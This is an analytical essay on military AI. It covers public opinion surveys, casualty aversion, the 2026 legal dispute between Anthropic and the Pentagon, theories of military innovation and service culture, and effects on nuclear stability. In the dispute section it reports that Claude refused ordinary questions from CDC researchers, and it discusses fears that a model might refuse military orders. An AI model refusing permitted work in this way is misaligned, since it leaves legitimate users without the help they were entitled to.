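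Caverley's theory predates today's military AI but applies easily to it. A remotely piloted drone already keeps the pilot out of danger, and software that flies it or picks out targets lets a small professional force do more. Press reports cited in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) credited AI-enabled target selection with letting the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets quickly in its 2026 air strikes on Iran. The strikes are consistent with the theory but do not test it, because the government might have gone to war even with slower targeting.

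In Caverley's theory, the median voter avoids the cost of war because the rich pay for expensive aircraft. Cheap drones may also change this. If AI makes effective weapons cheap, everyone's tax bill falls, inequality matters less, and rich voters have less reason to object.

The theory is more informative about how aggressive a democracy can become than about how it compares with an autocracy. A reviewer in a roundtable of the ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, argued that autocracies probably remain more aggressive. An autocrat can tax the poor or force them into the army, and his supporters may gain the most from a victory. On this view, machines remove a constraint on democracies that autocracies never had, which makes the two kinds of state more alike.

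Drones may also replace a worse use of force. A government that sends drones might otherwise have sent an army or done nothing, and the technology adds a use of force only in the second case. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke ran survey experiments on Americans because earlier arguments rested mostly on anecdotes, a few polls and speculation. They found that drones had important but nuanced effects on support for using force, which falls short of showing that drones generally make voters warlike.

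### Whether cheap force looks weak

Threats to use force may be less convincing when the force is easy to use. Many theorists of deterrence hold that a threat persuades when it requires some sacrifice, because a government that cared little would not make it. An opponent who faces only drones may conclude that the government would give up once its own soldiers started dying. The political scientist Amy Zegart has replied that drones can make threats more credible, because a government that loses no soldiers can sustain a campaign that its opponent cannot hope to outlast.

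Both arguments can be right. Suppose winning is worth 50 units of political support to a government, and it loses 10 units for each month it fights with soldiers and 2 for each month it fights with machines. It can justify fighting for five months with soldiers but 25 with machines. An opponent who planned to hold out for a year would outlast the soldiers but not the machines, which is Zegart's point.

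Now suppose the opponent does not know how much the government values victory, and both expect a ten-month campaign. Only a government that values victory at more than 100 would send soldiers, while any government that values it at more than 20 would send drones. The opponent therefore learns much less about the government's resolve when it sends drones. An opponent that can hit back hard enough to force soldiers into the fight has a reason to do so, because a government that values victory at 50 will then withdraw.

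Which argument applies depends on whether the opponent can make the war more damaging for the democracy. A militia with no long-range weapons usually can't, and it has good reason to believe that the drone attacks will continue. A nuclear-armed state can increase the damage almost without limit. If a democracy fights such a state only with machines, that state might escalate to test how committed the government is.

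### What the public will accept

Public opinion could restrain military AI if people objected to the machines themselves. To test whether they do, Jungherr and colleagues had the polling company Ipsos survey 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were. The uses differed in whether they involved killing and in how much they left to the machine.

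| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying possible targets for air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

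Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and it fell as the machine's role grew. In all nine countries, support was lowest for a system that destroys enemy units on its own.

Jungherr and colleagues then examined which attitudes were associated with combined support for all six uses, controlling for age, gender, education and country. The strongest predictor was a belief that AI benefits society, for example by helping the economy or helping governments manage crises. Hawkish views about military force came second. Moral opposition to letting machines make life-and-death decisions had a limited association with combined support and mattered mainly for the fully autonomous lethal system.

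That last result is partly due to the study's design. Only one of the six uses lets a machine kill without human intervention, so someone who objects to that use can approve of the other five and still get a high score. The study shows that this objection doesn't extend to military AI in general, but not that the objection itself is weak.

People who saw more risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use, contrary to what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that some respondents regard dangerous technology as a strategic necessity. Another explanation might be that people who think AI is powerful rate both its risks and its military value highly. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

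Horowitz and Maxey (2026) distinguish people who oppose autonomous weapons on moral grounds from those who oppose them because they expect the weapons to work badly. Better technology could win over only the second group. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which the risk of error changed opinion to a similar degree in each country. Support was highest in China, though it is hard to know how freely people there answer questions about their own army.

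Rivalry between countries can also weaken public opposition to military AI. In an older survey of American internet users by Brookings, a Washington think tank, 30 percent wanted the country to develop AI for warfare and 39 percent did not. When asked to suppose that adversaries were already developing it, 45 percent were in favour and 25 percent against.

Jungherr and colleagues say they did not observe whether public opinion affects policy. Experiments with decision-makers suggest it sometimes can. Chu and Recchia (2022) found that seeing public opinion data changed politicians' views on international issues, and Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force.

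American policy in 2026 has been at odds with polling on military AI. In a March poll of 2,200 people by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 66 percent said the military should have safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, and 18 percent said it should not. In a 25 February poll published by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, 53 percent would let AI companies restrict how the military uses their products, while 29 percent would require full access. Within days of that poll, the government punished a company for insisting on such restrictions.

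### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop its limits on use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin sets out these undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

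Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. He objected to mass surveillance because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions and could choose another supplier.

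Two days earlier, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had given the company until the evening of 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as essential to national security while the other treated the company as a danger to it.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for those that depended on it. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March was narrower and excluded it from supplying national security systems.

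The government's case rests on authority and reliability. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted by the news site MeriTalk, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a think tank aligned with Trump, argued that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a vital system creates operational uncertainty. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a war. He also said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission whenever it wanted an exception to the limits.

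Anthropic challenged the exclusion in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In August Lin ruled for the company on almost every claim. The 2010 law before her concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. The company could not see, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and the government no longer argued that it could. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. On 4 March, a day after the department formally designated the company a risk, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

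The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system. The law firm Steptoe, in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the majority therefore needed no proof of bad intent and asked only whether the secretary's judgement was reasonable. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain operations even if the company never touched the installed model.

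The two courts gave different weight to the same incidents. The appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She also noted that Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company did not object to the use of its tools in the operation.

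The Pentagon's strongest point, which nobody in the case disputes, is that it may buy from whomever it likes. A general cannot plan around software that might refuse an order, and voters cannot remove the head of a company. The government's case for such a broad punishment is weaker, because it conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. If the danger is that a model might refuse orders, the Pentagon has reason to test every supplier's models.

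Each side also claimed to speak for democracy. The government appealed to an elected president's command of the armed forces, and Anthropic to citizens' freedom from surveillance. Congress could have settled much of the quarrel beforehand by banning the two disputed uses, since a clause allowing all lawful uses would then have excluded them. But the laws it had passed dealt with procurement, and the judges had to apply them to an argument about the limits of military power.

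The exclusion from Pentagon contracts stands for now, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

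Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration. Asked on CNBC on 20 November whether the department still used Claude, Michael said it did not use it for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are broader than the two Anthropic defended at the end, so he may have been referring to its earlier terms.

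### Why a state bargains with firms it needs

The government wanted to punish a supplier that it was still trying to keep. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025), published before the dispute became public, explains why a state ends up in this position. When private companies have most of the expertise, the state gets better technology by leaving them alone, but it cannot be sure that they will build what it wants or keep the technology from rivals. Tighter control gives the state that assurance but makes the companies' expertise less useful or harder to obtain.

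They expect a government to favour the companies' competence when technology is changing fast, and control when competition with other powers is strong.

| Technological change | Geopolitical competition | What the state is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Build capacity together with firms |
| Strong | Moderate | Regulate softly, through voluntary guidelines and flexible contracts |
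| Moderate | Strong | Build its own capacity, so that it can do without the firms |
| Strong | Strong | Impose strict rules, monitor firms and punish those that break them |

Johansen and Kruck find that the United States has tried all four approaches over recent decades, in the order shown in the table, and has not been satisfied with any of them. The Pentagon's conduct in 2026 seems to fit the last row. It demanded the same clause from every AI supplier and imposed a severe penalty for refusal. As the theory predicts, it then gave up a capable model, in this case one from Anthropic, whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite" at the meeting where he threatened the company. According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC reported that the military had kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

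A firm's bargaining power depends on how easily the state can replace it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised the same concerns. But OpenAI says that its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Pentagon has accepted those terms, it may have objected less to Anthropic's limits than to who would decide when they applied, or to how publicly the company argued. Outsiders cannot judge how similar the two companies' terms are without reading the contracts.

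Companies can also influence the state from inside. In September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a study of future military technology, and named Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, among its leaders. Three watchdog groups have sued, saying that the project breaks the law requiring advisory committees to hold open meetings and have balanced membership. In November the judge called its work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" (IBTimes UK, *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*, 2026). A government that depends on firms may therefore give some of them a say in what it buys while excluding another for setting conditions.

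China's government has more ways than the US government to make a company comply. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and its company law provides for Communist Party organisations inside firms. In November 2020, days after the businessman Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech, the authorities halted the stock market launch of his company Ant Group. Ma did not sue the government, whereas Anthropic sued the US government, won one of its two cases and continued selling to other customers.

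Johansen and Kruck expect the trade-off in all advanced democratic military powers, but it should also apply to an autocracy that relies on inventive private firms. Chinese engineers who fear the state may take fewer risks or move abroad. An American firm can refuse in a published statement, whereas a Chinese firm's reluctance is likely to show up as delay or poor work, which outsiders would struggle to see. The state's legal power over firms also doesn't prove that the Chinese army gets what it wants from them.

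### Which effects reach a nuclear rival

A war that a government deliberately chooses does not count as instability in the sense used for nuclear rivals. Much of the effect of casualty aversion is on whether governments choose such wars. If machines make a democracy more willing to bomb a militia or a weak state, more people may die, but no nuclear power gains a reason to strike first.

The effect changes when the machines operate near a nuclear rival. Leaders who would not risk a crew might send drones or uncrewed submarines every day to watch the rival's missiles and submarines. The rival could then lose confidence that its weapons would survive an attack, which is the pressure that Schelling's *Q* represents. It might also be more willing to destroy uncrewed craft than crewed ones, because nobody would die. That could keep clashes small, or make them so common that one eventually escalates.

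Public attitudes seem to have less direct influence. None of the six uses in the nine-country survey involves nuclear weapons, and respondents object most clearly to machines that kill on their own. That objection concerns how states fight more than whether they strike first. Laws on human control of nuclear launch are a separate matter. The Brookings result does suggest that public opinion could feed arms competition, because support for military AI rises when people hear that adversaries are developing it. If publics or leaders on both sides react this way, each state's programme helps to justify the other's.

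Legislatures and courts can slow a government's use of AI, but they do the least in the most dangerous crises. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the ban on Anthropic while it considered the case, partly because it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges would have far less time in a nuclear crisis than they had in the Iran war.

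The bargain between governments and AI firms can affect stability through what the models do and what rivals learn. Amodei lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of Claude. Cyber operations against networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces are a common route to inadvertent escalation, and neither of Anthropic's two limits would have ruled out such operations. Changing suppliers during a war could also leave crews with a model whose errors they do not yet know.

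Governments in Beijing and Moscow could also learn from the dispute that the Pentagon demanded the right to use AI for every lawful purpose, and that one of its main suppliers thought AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Their planners might conclude that American autonomous weapons are still some way off, though a more fearful planner might focus on the demand and prepare for weapons that the Pentagon does not have. Lim's collection of *PLA Daily* articles runs to June 2026, four months after the ban, so a search of it could show how Chinese military writers interpreted the dispute.

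## Service cultures and what militaries choose to adopt

A government that has agreed terms with an AI supplier still has to get its armed services to use the product. In the United States, the army, navy, air force and Marine Corps make most decisions about what to buy, and their officers have firm ideas about which weapons matter. Armed services have often declined to adopt inventions that worked well in trials.

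### Why armed forces change how they fight

Scholars of military innovation disagree about what makes militaries change. Barry Posen makes the classic argument for civilian pressure in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He argues that services prefer their routines, so political leaders who fear a war have to push them to change. Other scholars point to rivalry between services, because competing for the same mission and money gives each a reason to offer something new. Stephen Rosen argues in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that a new way of fighting takes hold when senior officers create a promotion path for people who are good at it.

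Cultural explanations of what militaries adopt start from what officers already believe, and the aircraft carrier is the usual example. The Royal Navy invented it, but British admirals were committed to the battleship and at first valued aircraft almost entirely as spotters. American and Japanese officers were less committed to the battleship and saw that a carrier could strike on its own. Horowitz retells the story in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) because he expects AI to give armed forces a similar choice.

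*The Culture of Military Innovation* (Adamsky, 2010) argues that culture explains why the United States, the Soviet Union and Israel responded differently to the precision weapons, sensors and computers behind what strategists came to call the Revolution in Military Affairs. The Americans built the weapons for about a decade without rethinking how to fight with them. Soviet officers worked out a new theory of war before they had the equipment. The Israelis used the weapons in battle early but developed a theory late.

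The three cases in this comparison are weaker evidence than three independent cases would be because, as Farley (2010) points out in *Sunday Book Review*, they all belong to one larger story. American strategists, for instance, took part of their theory from Soviet writings that a Pentagon office translated in the 1980s. Money might also explain some of the pattern, since a state that cannot yet afford the computers may well write about them first.

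### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz's theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) centres on money and organisation. It covers major military innovations, meaning large changes in how armed forces fight, not every purchase of a new device. Such an innovation starts to spread at its "demonstration point", when other states first learn roughly what it can do. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima. Each state can then copy the innovation, look for a way to counter it, ally with or against its owner, or stay neutral.

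Whether copying succeeds depends on two requirements. Financial intensity is the money that an innovation demands. It depends mainly on the cost of each unit, and it is lower when civilian buyers want the same technology and help to pay for its development. Organisational capital is a military's capacity to change its doctrine, training and careers. *Book Review*, an essay on the theory in the Yale Review of International Studies, lists the three indicators Horowitz uses to measure it:

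- how broadly a service defines its task, which he judges from internal documents;
- how much of its budget goes to experiments;
- its age, which he counts from the last change of regime or the last major war the state lost. He expects older organisations to be more rigid.

He estimates how much organisational capital an innovation requires from the state that adopted it first.

A state can successfully adopt an innovation only if it has both the money and the organisational capital that the innovation requires. A rich military with rigid habits can therefore fail to adopt an innovation it could easily afford. Horowitz chose cases that differed widely in how much money and organisational capital they required.

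| Innovation | Money required | Organisational change required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Most navies chose to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Few states acquired them, and those that did widened their lead |
| Battleships of the dreadnought type | Medium | Medium | Germany gained on Britain, which had a large old fleet to replace |
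| Suicide terrorism | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not |

According to Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, terrorist groups found it hardest to switch methods when they had succeeded with older ones and had several layers of people who could veto a change. The book's theory also predicts that expensive innovations tend to favour states that are already strong, while cheap ones threaten them, and that innovations requiring a lot of reorganisation give the first adopters a longer lead.

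Critics have attacked the organisational half of the theory. In an H-Diplo/ISSF exchange, two critics of the terrorism case argued that a group's size would be a better measure of its flexibility than its age. The Yale essay goes further, arguing that the concept is so loosely defined that it risks circularity, because a state can be judged capable of adopting something simply because it did adopt it. Cultural explanations carry the same risk, as Horowitz himself acknowledges. The theory also largely leaves out how badly a state wants a weapon. North Korea built nuclear weapons with one of the world's poorest economies because its rulers were willing to sacrifice almost anything for them.

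### What the theory predicts for AI

Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which made many weapons possible without being weapons themselves. Training an advanced model is expensive because it takes a lot of computing hardware, but the finished model is software, which people can copy and run far more cheaply.

In 2018 he therefore described two possible futures. If military AI grows out of commercial products, it will spread fast and nobody will keep a lead for long. Rivals with systems of similar quality will then compete in numbers and in how well they reorganise around the technology. In the Battle of France in 1940, for example, both sides had tanks, radios and aircraft, and Germany won largely because it used them together more effectively. If the important systems have no civilian equivalent, as may be true of software that coordinates a whole battle, AI will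 spread slowly and the gains will stay with a few great powers.

Developments since then look more like the commercial future. The Pentagon has put commercial language models into its targeting software, and a Ukrainian start-up sells AI guidance for drones at $300 a unit. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects first-mover advantages to be limited in most areas of AI and again warns that using it well could require a lot of organisational change.

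That change will be harder in some cases than in others. Software that sorts drone video does not threaten anyone's career, so Horowitz expected Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began with that task, to be fairly easy to adopt. Swarms of cheap drones, however, could take status and money away from the pilots who lead an air force. He attributes the end of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, to this kind of resistance.

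### Why a pilots' air force bought drones

The US Air Force has been the main American buyer of drones over the past 30 years, although by the same reasoning it should have been the last service to buy them, because its leaders are mostly fighter pilots. Horowitz called it relatively hesitant in 2018. Schneider and MacDonald (2025) try to explain why it bought so many in *The Hand Behind Unmanned*. They became curious at a Marine base, where troops said they had little trust in remotely controlled aircraft to strike close to their own positions, and one Marine then said that such weapons were inevitable, like it or not.

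Uncrewed weapons, broadly defined, include mines, torpedoes, missiles and satellites as well as drones. This raises the question of why the United States bought so many large, remotely piloted aircraft rather than other uncrewed weapons. Technical progress made all of these weapons possible, so it cannot explain the choice among them. Nor can the size of the budget, because someone still has to decide how to spend it.

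*The Hand Behind Unmanned* uses process tracing, according to New Books Network's *The Rise of Unmanned Warfare*. This method involves following a case step by step and checking whether each link in a proposed causal chain left evidence. In a review for the Australian Army's research centre, Rhodes praises the wealth of documents behind the book and its interviews with officials who made many of the decisions, including former defence secretary Bill Perry and former deputy secretary Bob Work.

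They find that two beliefs strongly influenced what the services bought. One was that technology transforms war in sudden leaps, and that whoever adopts the right technology wins. Its champion was Andrew Marshall, who for decades ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small group of strategists inside the Pentagon. Marshall had no money for weapons, but he taught and encouraged junior officers and academics, some of whom later rose to positions where they could act on his ideas.

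The other belief was that Americans will support a war only if few of their soldiers die. Officers took this belief from Vietnam, and Schneider and MacDonald find that it lasted longer than Marshall's idea because it came from lived experience. Schneider, who joined the air force in 2005, recalled at the book's launch at the Hoover Institution in March 2025 that her instructors taught it as an important part of strategy. She learned only in graduate school that later research had qualified it, finding that Americans accept casualties more readily when they believe in a war and expect to win. A service can therefore keep buying weapons based on a view of the public that scholars have already revised.

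Schneider ranks service identity above both beliefs. On this point she and MacDonald follow Carl Builder, whose *The Masks of War* (1989) linked each American service's self-image to the technology it invests in. Uncrewed weapons that support a service's self-image get funding, while others struggle to.

| Service | How it sees its role | What followed for uncrewed weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | Winning wars through strategic air power, with crewed aircraft at the centre | Large, expensive drones, and now uncrewed fighters to accompany crewed ones |
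| Navy | Several strong communities (carriers, surface ships, submarines) that compete with each other | Great reluctance; it turned a planned armed carrier drone into a refuelling aircraft |
| Army | Large ground wars, which leaves its part in a conflict with China unclear | Limited interest in small drones, although they suit infantry and artillery |
| Marine Corps | Being the best at whatever the mission is | The readiest to experiment, but its budget comes through the Navy |

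In a review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* for Air University Press, Hutto highlights the book's cultural explanation for the Air Force's interest in drones: the Air Force feels insecure as an independent service, so it claimed the new drone missions that the hunt for al-Qaeda created. Schneider added a personal motive. General John Jumper, a fighter pilot who became one of the drones' most important backers, had been closely involved in the difficult rescue of a pilot shot down over Bosnia by Serb forces. The Air Force also chose aircraft that could do some of its traditional work, so buying them did not force it to rethink that work.

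Rhodes thinks the book pays too little attention to military demand. The Predator was not especially advanced, but it could watch a place for far longer than crewed aircraft could sustain over a long campaign. That alone might have persuaded a service with no particular culture to buy it. The CIA, which did much to bring the Predator into use, hardly appears in the book. A comparison with an organisation that had no pilots' tradition to protect would have helped separate the influence of culture from that of usefulness.

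Hutto objects that Schneider and MacDonald credit champions such as Marshall with seizing their moment, although much of the story suggests that events determined the outcome. Marshall was close to success when the attacks of September 2001 turned the Pentagon towards a different kind of war. Hutto calls the causal process "somewhat ambiguous", and the criticism is fair. Schneider and MacDonald studied one country and a handful of wars, and they already knew the outcome, so it is hard to say how much difference a champion, a belief or a service's identity made on its own.

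A prediction made in advance is a better test. Schneider said at the launch that the Marines would be the most likely to adopt large numbers of cheap robotic weapons. Adoption-capacity theory makes the same prediction because the Marine Corps defines its task more broadly than the Army does. Even if the prediction proved correct, that would not show which theory was right. The evidence so far is mixed. By 2026 the Marines had six short courses for drone operators, but the Army had also opened a drone school and planned to obtain millions of drones within two or three years.

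### The Apache and the Shadow

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives a closer view of how culture affects a programme after a service has adopted it. Steckler is a former Army aviation officer whose squadron took part.

In Iraq in 2006 an Army unit, Task Force ODIN, paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. The drones watched continuously and relayed radio messages that hills or distance would have blocked. The unit's soldiers experimented constantly and assigned each aircraft according to the mission. A.T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, said that missions succeeded 80 percent of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95 percent when they worked together. His figures do not come from a controlled comparison, and the two groups of missions may have differed in difficulty.

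In 2014 the Army began to pair Apaches with a different drone, the Shadow, under a single command, as a stopgap for a scout helicopter it was retiring. It chose the Shadow because soldiers knew the aircraft and an Apache pilot could take control of it. The drone was meant to scout and mark targets for the Apache, much as the Royal Navy's first carrier aircraft had spotted for battleships. An officer in the first squadron to deploy this way said he wanted Shadow operators to think like gun pilots, but nobody seems to have asked whether gun pilots should also change how they thought.

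Pairing the Shadow drone with the Apache helicopter worked badly. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Pilots who were already busy had to deal with faults in the link between the two aircraft. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. A former operator told Steckler that infantry units had valued the same drone when it only gathered information for them.

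The Army nevertheless kept the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the idea, and was still publishing favourable papers in 2024, months after announcing that the programme would end. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who persist and report success and gives junior leaders no channel for bad news. Chinese officers may hide problems because they fear a purge, and the American case suggests that an ordinary wish for promotion can do some of the same damage.

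Culture was only one cause. The Shadow was an ageing design, and a better drone might have changed the pilots' minds. Steckler describes eight barriers, including culture, procurement rules, politics, manufacturing and testing. Still, the Army's attachment to helicopters helps to explain why it chose an ageing drone for this job and why it took so long to stop using it.

### Replicator, Maven and the war in Iran

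Pressure from civilian leaders doesn't necessarily overcome these preferences. In 2023 the Biden administration launched the Replicator Initiative, which promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, exploding drones that cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine. Replicator had no budget line, so the money came through the services, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. The initiative also brought no changes in doctrine or organisation, and units received the weapons with no guidance on how to use them.

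AI strengthens the case for cheaper weapons. Most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Steckler cites an estimate by the think tank CSIS that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If a $1,000 drone has a 15 percent chance of reaching its target, each arrival costs about $6,700. Adding a $300 guidance unit that raises the chance to 75 percent cuts the cost to about $1,700, so the price of one Switchblade would pay for nearly 60 arrivals. Many drones that arrive still do little damage because their strikes are not very precise.

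In the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He said this would require armed forces to reinvent how they operate, not just add AI to existing work.

The war in Iran has so far shown the more modest kind of change. Maven now combines image recognition with language models. Steckler quotes an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, as saying that image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, an average of about 340 a day, or 7 percent of the 5,000 it could reportedly process. If the official's figures are right, processing capacity was no longer the main limit on the campaign.

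Steckler judges that this speed has brought little strategic success. He compares the target count to the hundreds of thousands of attack flights over Vietnam, which were a notoriously poor measure of progress. Destroying a target helps only if its loss changes what the enemy government can do or is willing to accept, and Maven does not determine whether it will. The software made American forces faster at a kind of air campaign they already knew how to run, which is also why they put up little resistance to it. The disappointing result does not show that service culture was at fault, because a bombing campaign can fail for political reasons whatever organisation runs it.

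### When war overrides culture

Ukraine's experience could support the view that culture doesn't matter much. Its senior leaders at first resisted first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video link, and later resisted drones on fibre-optic cables, because both seemed too crude. They gave way because the front line needed the drones. Ukraine cut the time it takes to test and approve an uncrewed system from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. One soldier told Steckler that his comrades stop using whatever doesn't work.

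Schneider and MacDonald accept much of this objection. At the launch Schneider called war "the final arbiter on innovation" and said the services fall back on their identities when there is no war. Their main case supports the point. General Atomics, the company behind the Predator and the Reaper, put its own money into drones before the Pentagon showed much demand for them, and Schneider thinks the company would probably have failed without the attacks of 2001.

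The United States provides a similar example. At the launch in March 2025, Horowitz wondered why the Army had nothing like the Shahed, a long-range Iranian drone that costs less than $100,000. That summer SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract to build a copy called LUCAS, and the drone was flying in combat in Iran less than a year later. It is not yet clear whether the company can make it in large numbers.

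But Ukraine was fighting for its existence, and a military that isn't may learn far more slowly. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Army and Marine Corps took several years to start serious work on a new counterinsurgency doctrine, and delays in supplying mine-resistant vehicles led to hundreds of deaths. Urgency also can't quickly fix some shortages. American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and a government cannot build new factories in the first week of a war.

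The timing matters most between nuclear powers. A long conventional war may gradually weaken a service's habits, but a nuclear crisis could be over in days, and both sides would enter it with whatever their services had chosen to buy in peacetime.

### What a rival fears

A service's preferences affect strategic stability first by shaping the arsenal that exists when a crisis begins. The Reaper is slow and needs skies without strong air defences, so a fleet of them worries a militia much more than it worries Russia or China. Hutto lists what Schneider and MacDonald think the United States neglected in order to buy such aircraft. The list includes cruise and ballistic missiles, which would have alarmed a nuclear rival more. It also includes strategic early warning and communications that could survive an attack, which would have made American leaders surer that they could retaliate. This spending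 choice may therefore have made the rival feel safer and the United States less safe.

Choosing many cheap weapons over a few costly ones can also be both stabilising and destabilising. Expensive aircraft on a small number of bases give an opponent a reason to attack early, since it could destroy much of the force at once. Thousands of dispersed drones would not create this incentive, but they would give their owner a cheap way to wear down air defences, and a rival whose nuclear forces depend on those defences might fear them more than the aircraft.

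Culture can also delay the adoption of weapons that would most harm stability. Radio control works poorly under water, so uncrewed submarines need a great deal of autonomy, and a navy with many of them might use them to follow a rival's missile submarines. Schneider thinks the US Navy should concentrate its work on autonomy in this area. But she also finds that the Navy's identity is harder to change than any other service's, and that the idea has no champion among its submariners. As long as that remains true, rivals' submarines may be somewhat safer.

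A rival sees little of this reluctance. Horowitz expected in 2018 that governments unable to measure each other's progress in AI would assume the worst. A Chinese planner who took the Replicator announcement at face value would have prepared for thousands of autonomous weapons by 2025, but there were only hundreds. The Army's papers on the Apache and the Shadow would have misled both American and foreign readers. Maven's pace in Iran, by contrast, is public and impressive. A rival who judges by announcements and strike counts could therefore overestimate how far American forces have changed, and build more weapons or automate its own forces in response.

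If American services adopt new weapons slowly in peacetime and quickly once a serious war begins, a rival that has already fielded such weapons has its greatest advantage at the start. A rival that understands this delay might see a reason to strike early.

Pressure to catch up risks producing Horowitz's worst case, an enthusiastic military that fields AI before it is reliable. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent and the office's budget by 80 percent. Under those conditions, caution lower in the chain of command can protect against mistakes. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler presents the delay as a failure of doctrine and training, but if nobody had trained the crew to use the update, waiting may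 also have been good judgement.

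## Crew culture, trust and accidents with automated systems

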